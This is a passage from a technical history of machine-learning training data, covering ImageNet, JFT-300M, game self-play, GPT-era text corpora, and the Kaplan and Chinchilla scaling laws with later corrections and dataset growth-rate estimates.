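The web also had plenty of pictures, but they lacked reliable labels. In 2010 PASCAL VOC, then a standard test of object recognition, had 19,737 images in 20 categories. The TinyImages collection had 80 million images, but each was only 32 × 32 pixels, and no one had checked that it matched its search term. ImageNet's makers wanted a collection that was both large and checked. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains how they built it.

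The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. The team searched for each category's names on several image search engines. Each query returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures, so the team also ran queries with a broader word added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

People then checked the results through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays its users for small tasks. A worker saw a set of pictures with a definition and marked the ones that contained the object. Workers make mistakes and disagree, so each picture needed several votes, and the number depended on the category. Five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. To set the number, the team first collected at least ten votes on each picture in a sample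 from the category and calculated how likely a picture was to contain the object after a given set of votes. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until that probability passed a threshold.

About 49,000 workers went through more than 160 million candidate images for ImageNet between 2008 and 2010. By 2014 the dataset had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. An independent group checked a sample of the categories and agreed with 99.7 percent of the labels.

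Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean the 1.28 million training images in a subset made for an annual competition with 1,000 categories. Those categories include 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook. The organisers added many of the breeds in 2012, replacing 90 other categories, to test finer distinctions.

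### What AlexNet showed

In the competition, a system could name five categories for each picture and made an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet had 60 million parameters. Training it took about 90 passes over the images, which lasted five to six days on two graphics processors.

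AlexNet's large margin over the runner-up was mostly due to its method, since every team had the same 1.28 million images. But the size of the dataset made that method practical. AlexNet had nearly 50 parameters per training image and could easily have memorised a smaller collection. Even with ImageNet, its developers had to crop and mirror the images at random to prevent memorisation.

They also measured the effect of more data. A single network trained on the competition images had an error rate of 18.2 percent. Another network, which had one extra layer and was first trained on all of ImageNet (about 15 million images at the time), had an error rate of 16.6 percent. With the extra layer and about twelve times as many images, the network made about a tenth fewer errors. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on the larger collection. Without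 those two, the error rate was 16.4 percent, which would still have won easily.

### Three hundred million images

Five years later, researchers had much larger networks and faster processors but were still training on the same million or so images. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much more data would help, using JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images (*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, 2017).

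An algorithm, rather than people, labelled these images. It chose 375 million labels from over a billion candidates, using the text of web pages, the links between them and the behaviour of users. This led to mistakes, such as labelling some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses "tortoise".

Sun and colleagues trained a network of 101 layers on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full 300 million. They then trained each version further on COCO, a smaller dataset for finding objects in pictures, and measured its average precision there, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores lay close to a straight line when the number of images was on a logarithmic axis:

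score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

The paper shows this relation in plots but gives no values for a and b. Two scores in its tables allow a rough estimate of b, if the researchers trained both versions on COCO in the same way. The score was 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million, so a tenfold increase in images raised it by about 4.9 points. Each further gain of that size would require another tenfold increase.

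Some of the gain came from longer training. Each network made four passes over its sample, so a network with ten times the images also had ten times the training. On the full collection, going from 1.3 passes to 4 raised the score from 35.0 to 36.8 with no new images. The hand-checked ImageNet data also did well for its size. The same kind of network scored 34.5 after 150 passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million images, higher than it scored after four passes over 30 million JFT images. Both networks had processed between 100 and 200 million images, counting repeats.

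Larger networks benefited more from the additional data. Moving from ImageNet to JFT gained 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer network. Emam and colleagues, who surveyed this work, report that a later study with Instagram pictures also found the logarithmic pattern and the dependence on model size. They regard the published gains as a lower bound, because training on JFT took two months on 50 processors and Sun and colleagues could not search for the best settings.

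A collection this large may also contain the test images. Sun and colleagues found near-copies of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in JFT. Removing these from the test hardly changed the results.

The number of training images grew by an average factor of 1.35 a year between ALVINN's 1,200 in 1989 and ImageNet's 1.28 million in 2012. It then grew by a factor of about 3 a year, to 300 million in 2017. The faster rate comes from a single jump, which Google could make because it ran an image search engine and did not use human labelling.

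### Games, where data costs only computing time

In a game, the simulator applies the rules, produces the next position and calculates the score. A developer who wants twice as many timesteps can run the simulator for twice as long, so the limit on dataset size is the price of computing.

DeepMind's 2013 Atari agent learned each game from 10 million frames. In 2015, the company published a stronger version that played 49 games and trained for 50 million timesteps on each, equivalent to about 38 days of continuous play at normal speed.

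DeepMind's Go programs moved from collected data to generated data within two years. AlphaGo, which beat the professional player Lee Sedol in 2016, began with about 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs had played on the internet. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. For each position, its network estimated how good each possible move was and who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first estimate. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to match the choices from the search and the actual winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

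After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the two runs produced around 1 billion and 6 billion timesteps.

Each of those timesteps took a lot of computing to produce, because the program explored 1,600 continuations for every move. Over the three-day run, the network made roughly 1.6 trillion evaluations to generate the data, while training used only about 1.4 billion positions. Nearly all the computing therefore went into making the data, whereas a developer who downloads text from the web uses nearly all their computing for training.

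AlphaZero, a more general successor, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten months.

This approach depends on an accurate simulator and a clear measure of success. A Go program has both, because the rules determine the result of every move and who wins. ALVINN's road images also came from a simulator, but they only approximated real roads, so ALVINN had to drive the van in conditions that differed from its training data.

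### Speech and text

Speech data needs a written transcript, which made it expensive to collect. The English training set for Baidu's 2015 system Deep Speech 2 included 80 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, 300 hours of telephone calls from the early-1990s Switchboard collection, and 2,000 hours of calls from a collection made a decade later. Baidu added 8,600 hours of its own. The full set was about forty times as large as Switchboard, which has about 4 million words when hours are converted to words at Epoch AI's rate.

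Some of Baidu's recordings were long clips that already had rough transcripts, so they did not have to be transcribed from scratch. Software matched the text to the sound, cut the clips at pauses and discarded pieces where the text and sound did not seem to match. As with JFT, the developers accepted some wrong labels to get more data.

Text needed no labels if the task was to predict words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which turns each word into a list of numbers by training a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The method was so simple that it could process 1.6 billion words in less than a day, and Google later published the lists of numbers it had produced from about 100 billion words of news.

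Mikolov's team tested the results with analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man". With 24 million words of text and 50 numbers per word, 13 percent of the answers were right. Increasing only the text, to 783 million words, raised this to 23 percent. Increasing only the numbers per word, to 600, raised it to 24 percent, and increasing both raised it to 50 percent. As with JFT, larger models gained more from additional data.

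Notable language systems trained on fewer than 200,000 words still appeared as late as 2014, but after 2016 nearly all were trained on more than 100 million.

### Predictable error curves

By 2017, studies in several domains had provided evidence that more data helped, but they differed in design and in how they described the improvement. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) applied one procedure to leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. They shuffled each training set and cut it into portions that doubled in size, starting in some cases from a thousandth of the data. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples.

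In every domain, the error followed a power law over a wide range:

error = α × mᵝ

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative exponent. On a chart with logarithmic axes in both directions, this is a straight line with slope β. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by kᵝ, so the amount of data needed to halve the error is

k = 2^(1/|β|)

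| Task | Exponent β | Change in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (first guess) | −0.309 | −51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition (characters) | −0.299 | −50% | 10 times |
| Translation (tokens) | −0.128 | −26% | 225 times |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | −19% | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | −14% | 39,000 times |

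The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, and the larger multiples go far beyond what the researchers tested. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the language modelling figures measure loss and the others measure the share of wrong answers. Even within image classification, the exponent depends on how errors are counted, and it was −0.488 when the model had five guesses.

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that four times or twice the data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why real systems improved so much more slowly. They also found that a better model did not change the exponent. Two quite different designs for word-based language models had almost the same exponent, and a different training algorithm for the character-based models lowered the error by about 5 percent at every dataset size without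 making the curve noticeably steeper. Banko and Brill, by contrast, had found that some methods gained more from new data than others.

The power law has limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image models did no better than guessing. At the other end, the curve must flatten, because some labels are wrong and some examples are truly ambiguous. Hestness and colleagues saw this final plateau only in toy problems. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) makes the related point that a straight line on logarithmic axes is correct only if the error would eventually fall to zero. Otherwise the formula needs an added constant:

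error = α × mᵝ + γ

A plateau can also appear because the model is too small. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Model size may help explain why two teams got different results from the same 11,940 hours of speech. Ten times the data cut the error by about 40 percent in the Deep Speech 2 experiments, which kept the model at 68 million parameters, and by 50 percent in those of Hestness and colleagues, who enlarged the model as the data grew. The teams also measured error differently, with Deep Speech 2 counting wrong words and Hestness and colleagues counting wrong characters.

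The models did not have to grow as fast as the data. With ten times as much data, the best word-based language model had about five times as many parameters, and the best image model had slightly under four times as many.

Hestness and colleagues found it curious that Sun's team had described a logarithmic relation rather than a power law. The two are almost impossible to tell apart over the range that Sun's team tested. A logarithmic curve and a power law for the remaining error, both drawn through the scores for 30 million and 300 million images, each predict a score of 34.5 for 100 million. They differ only far outside the data, where the logarithmic formula would eventually give scores above 100.

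*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) notes that these curves showed that a power law existed but could not be used to predict the error of a particular model on a particular amount of data. Developers still had no formula for dividing a fixed budget between a larger model and more data. They needed one most in language modelling, where error fell most slowly as data increased. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much, and text was the only kind of data in their study that developers could collect from the web without paying anyone to label it.

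## 2018 to 2022: language models and the scaling laws that tied data to compute

Until the late 2010s, a system that answered questions or translated sentences usually needed labelled examples of that task. In next-token prediction, the correct answer is simply the next token in the text, so developers could train on unlabelled web pages, and their main job became deciding which pages were good enough. OpenAI trained its early GPT models this way on a growing scale.

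### The text behind GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

According to *GPT* (2018), a set of notes on GPT-1, OpenAI pretrained the 2018 model on BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books, and then trained it further on labelled examples of each task.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on WebText, a dataset of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to before the end of 2017. Each link needed at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for votes from other users. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes this threshold as a rough test of whether people found a page interesting or useful. According to OpenAI, the dataset had 8 million pages and more than ten times as much data as GPT-1 was trained on. If GPT-2's training data had about 8 billion words, GPT-1's had fewer than 800 million.

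GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without any labelled examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave it a document and questions from a test called CoQA. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. OpenAI attributes this to the variety of its training text, since web pages contain many natural demonstrations of tasks.

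The Reddit filter yields good pages, but not many. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took 41 monthly collections from 2016 to 2019, which held 45 terabytes of compressed text. They used software to keep the pages that resembled reference collections of known quality and to remove near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent of the original. They then added four smaller sources that they considered better.

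| Source | Passes | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (a larger WebText) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

The pool held 499 billion tokens, but Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, including repeats. They drew more often on the sources they trusted, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times and left out over half of the Common Crawl text. They used so few tokens because they followed the new scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured training larger models on fewer tokens than was usual. A single pass over the whole pool would have taken two thirds more compute.

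GPT-3's dataset size therefore depends on whether one counts the text available or the text used. Based on the number of passes listed in the table, GPT-3 was trained on about 180 billion distinct tokens of Common Crawl, 24 billion of Books2 and all 34 billion of the other sources. The total is 238 billion, less than half of the 499 billion that Epoch AI's conversion starts from.

Training on web text also made models harder to test, because test questions often appear online. Brown and colleagues tried to remove these questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

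### The 2020 advice: grow the model faster than the data

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network used in the GPT models, on WebText2. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Like Hestness and colleagues in 2017, they found power laws. With N for parameters and D for tokens, the loss was

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 when data was plentiful

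loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 when the model was large enough

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6 percent. But a developer with a fixed budget cannot freely double both. In these symbols, the usual approximation for training compute (C) is

C ≈ 6ND

so a model with twice the parameters can process only half as many tokens for the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the division that gave the lowest loss at each budget and found

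N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." It found that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best use of a compute budget was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

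Kaplan and colleagues' equations could not all hold indefinitely. They recommended growing data as C^0.27, but preventing overfitting (memorising the training text at the expense of performance on new text) required growing it as C^0.54. At the recommended rate, the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. They thought that point was many orders of magnitude away, but Meta used almost exactly that much compute for Llama 2 in 2023, and a year later trained a better model with nearly 50 times as much.

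For two years, developers enlarged their models and left the amount of text almost unchanged:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

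### Chinchilla: three ways to find the best division

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, the developer of Gopher, concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that all of these models were too large for their data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the exponents a and b in N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ.

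One method used training curves. The team trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded how the loss fell as compute accumulated. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. A line through these points gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

In another method, they fixed the compute at each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the compute before they had seen enough text. These best sizes gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51.

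For the remaining method, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens.

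The best division of a budget follows from the formula. At fixed compute, a model with 1 percent more parameters gets about 1 percent fewer tokens. The term for model size then falls by α percent and the term for data rises by β percent. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β), or 0.46 and 0.54 with the fitted values.

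All three methods thus called for model and data to grow at about the same rate, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant. The training-curve method gave the following sizes:

| Parameters | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 21 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 21 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 21 |
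| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 22 |

This is the source of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on less than a tenth of the text it needed under this rule. The last rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the trend bends at high compute budgets, which would favour even smaller models and more data.

The results rely on the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out some operations, so the team checked it by counting the operations in each part of the network. For six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

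### The test against Gopher

The team tested the new estimates directly using Gopher's known compute budget. The estimates put the best model for that budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, and the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent, a level Chinchilla passed more than a year early. On another collection of 62 tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

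Chinchilla also predicted text better in every part of a standard collection. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large, was more likely to include the test passages.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla's developers also used a newer training algorithm and stored the weights more precisely during training, and both changes helped in small experiments. They had only two large models to compare, with nothing in between. A smaller experiment tested the two scaling laws more directly. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the best model size was 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.9 billion under the new one. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower final loss.

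### Correcting the formula

The three methods agreed on the exponents, but at Chinchilla's scale the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated the difference in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour.

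The published formula fitted these points badly. The reported uncertainty was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had fewer than 500. One of the lead researchers on the 2022 paper then confirmed that the fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The averaged errors were so small that the software stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate, because it increased the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

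| | E | A | B | α | β | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | about 20 |

With the corrected values, all three methods agree, and the formula shows where Gopher lost ground:

| | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, including E |
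|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla's smaller size added 0.031 to the loss, but its additional training text removed 0.057. Under the corrected formula, the best model for Chinchilla's compute would have about 73 billion parameters and be trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very close to what the team trained.

### Why the two laws disagreed

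Both teams had trained similar models on similar text, yet for ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended 1.9 times the data and Hoffmann's team recommended 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so measurements taken partway through a run came before the learning rate had finished falling. This made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

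Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They reproduced the 2020 set-up and then corrected one feature at a time, using over 900 training runs. Their starting point was the 2020 exponent of 0.88, before an adjustment for batch size that had brought it down to the published 0.73. The results on one of their two text collections were:

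| Set-up | Exponent a for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered to match each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Training settings tuned to each size, constant rate after warmup | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

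The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10 percent for the larger models in the study and about 90 percent for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size, so small models needed extra text to complete it. Both problems made small models seem to need more data than they did, which made the best amount of data appear to grow slowly with compute.

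The same year, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to how each team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but half of those in a model with about 20 million. Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the Chinchilla formula and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

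The two studies attribute different amounts to counting, since Porian and colleagues needed several other corrections to reach 0.50. But both found that the errors mattered most in small models and that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause. Both also supported the Chinchilla exponents.

### How fast data has to grow

If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at 20, the amount of data follows directly from the compute. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

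C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

D = √(C/0.3)

Data therefore grows as the square root of compute. For Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula returns 1.4 trillion tokens. If compute grows by a factor g each year, data has to grow by √g. Compute growth of 4.4 times a year, for example, implies

√4.4 ≈ 2.1

times as much data each year, and a model that is also 2.1 times as large. Exponents from 0.49 to 0.54, the range from the different methods, all give a yearly factor of 2.1 or 2.2.

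Under the 2020 law, the same growth in compute would have required only 4.4^0.27 ≈ 1.5 times as much data each year. Over a decade, the data required would grow about 55-fold under the 2020 law and about 1,650-fold under Chinchilla's. Web text growing at 3 percent a year would increase by only a third over the same period. Chinchilla thus made the supply of text a much more pressing concern than it had seemed in 2020.

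The square-root rule is a recommendation that assumes a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, and actual datasets may grow faster or slower. For any ratio r, D = √(rC/6), so raising the ratio tenfold requires about 3.2 times as much data for the same compute.

### Training past 20 tokens per parameter

Developers soon raised the ratio far more than tenfold. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. That budget leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Over a model's lifetime, the total is

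total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens in use

A smaller model takes less compute per token, both in training and in use, but needs more training tokens to reach the same quality. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated when choosing a smaller model reduces total compute. In one example, a developer expects a model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. This would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOP with a 13-billion-parameter model and 2.8 × 10²² with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model to the same quality takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17 percent of the total for training and use. The exact saving is uncertain because the calculation uses the original Chinchilla values, which were badly fitted.

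The strategy would fail if small models stopped improving after some amount of text. To check, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling at the end. Only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, went up to 10,000; the others stopped at 1,000 or below. They also found that a formula fitted only to ratios below 100 overestimates the benefit of more text at extreme ratios.

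Meta and Alibaba have both trained small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) show:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 |
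| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

Meta describes its largest model as roughly compute-optimal by its own scaling laws, even though it was trained on twice as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla. Meta trained its smaller models on much more data than is compute-optimal so that they would perform better for the same running cost.

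The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the extra compute this required for Llama 3 8B. The formula predicts the same loss for a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens, which would have needed 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³. The smaller model needs 52 billion fewer operations per token when in use, so it makes up for the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. The real break-even point probably comes later, because the formula likely underestimates the loss of a model trained on so many tokens per parameter.

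Alibaba trained Qwen3 models of every size on 36 trillion tokens. Once a developer has prepared a dataset for its largest model, training a small one on the same data takes comparatively little additional compute. The 0.6-billion-parameter model needed about a fiftieth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter one. All of these models have the same dataset size on a chart like Our World in Data's, so a model near the top is no longer necessarily large.

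### What newer work changes

Research since 2025 has generally supported the figure of 20 for the problem Hoffmann and colleagues studied. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the recommended ratio withstands sizable perturbations. But the best ratio depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

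Scaling laws are less reliable when they are fitted to too narrow a range of experiments. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, and no fit can reliably separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas to runs with a single ratio and uses them to predict runs with other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the Chinchilla formula averaged 0.78 and the 2020 formula 0.50. Such fits are a poor guide for developers who plan to train at 1,000 tokens per parameter.

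The newer practice of having a model attempt the same problem many times favours even higher ratios of training tokens to parameters, because repeated attempts multiply the compute needed to run the model and so make a small one more attractive. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that training past 20 tokens per parameter then makes the best use of the combined compute for training and running. It gives figures of about 290 for Llama 2 7B and 889 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, but mislabels them as multiples of the recommended ratio. They are tokens per parameter, about 14 and 44 times the recommended 20.

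The design of the models has changed as well. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion of them for any one token. Training compute depends on the active parameters:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that as the number of experts rises, the best model for a given compute budget has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise finds that models using a smaller share of their parameters for each token should have more total parameters but fewer active ones, and that these models reach a lower loss at every budget tested. By the formula, halving the active parameters at fixed compute doubles the number of training tokens. Developers who adopt this design to use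 compute more efficiently therefore need more text for the same budget.

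## 2022 to 2026: measuring the growth rate, and why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of how fast language datasets grow range from a factor of 1.7 to 3.7 a year. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies a dataset's size by about 160 and the higher rate by about 480,000. All these estimates draw on Epoch AI's database, so they differ mainly because analysts chose different systems and different years.

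### The first estimates

Epoch AI's staff published their first growth rates for training data in 2022. They had collected dataset sizes for just over 200 systems, sorted them by domain and fitted a straight line to each domain on a logarithmic axis. The last two columns convert each slope to a growth factor and a doubling time.

| Domain | Systems | Smallest and largest dataset | OOM a year (95% interval) | Growth factor | Doubling time |
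|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 79 | 100 and 2 trillion words | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.28) | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Vision | 55 | 2,000 and 3 billion images | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.11) | 1.2 | 40 months |
| Speech | 13 | 900 and 3 trillion words | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.30) | 1.6 | 17 months |
| Games | 12 | 700,000 and 400 billion timesteps | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.15) | 1.2 | 40 months |
| Recommendation | 11 | 100 million and 10 billion | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.47) | 1.1 | 72 months |
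| Drawing from text | 10 | 60,000 and 4 billion | 0.43 (0.17 to 0.64) | 2.7 | 8 months |

Only the estimates in the first two rows are based on a reasonable number of systems. The interval for recommendation runs from no growth to nearly tripling every year, and Epoch AI's staff drew no conclusions from the four smaller domains. Growth in vision was slow partly because researchers kept reusing the same datasets. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used either MNIST or ImageNet.

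The largest speech dataset is listed at 3 trillion words, which seems implausibly large. At Epoch AI's rate of 13,680 words an hour, that would be about 220 million hours, or 25,000 years, of recordings. If the entry was calculated with the mistaken multiplier from the Deep Speech 2 example, which is 60 times too large, the dataset would contain about 3.7 million hours, which is still very large but possible. The error may therefore have reached the database, in which case the trend line for speech data is too steep.

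### Later estimates are faster

For their forecast of text supply, Villalobos and colleagues used only the large language models in the database, about 80 systems published between 2010 and 2024. They found that dataset size grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.4 times, with a 95 percent interval of 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude. In January 2025, Our World in Data reported that since 2010 training data had doubled every nine to ten months across all domains and tripled every year for language models. Epoch AI gives the highest figure, 3.7 times a year for language datasets, next to a table of models up to August 2025.

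| Estimate | Systems | Period | OOM a year | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Language | 1990 to 2022 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | Large language models | 2010 to 2024 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 9.5 months |
| Our World in Data | All domains | 2010 to October 2024 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 9 to 10 months |
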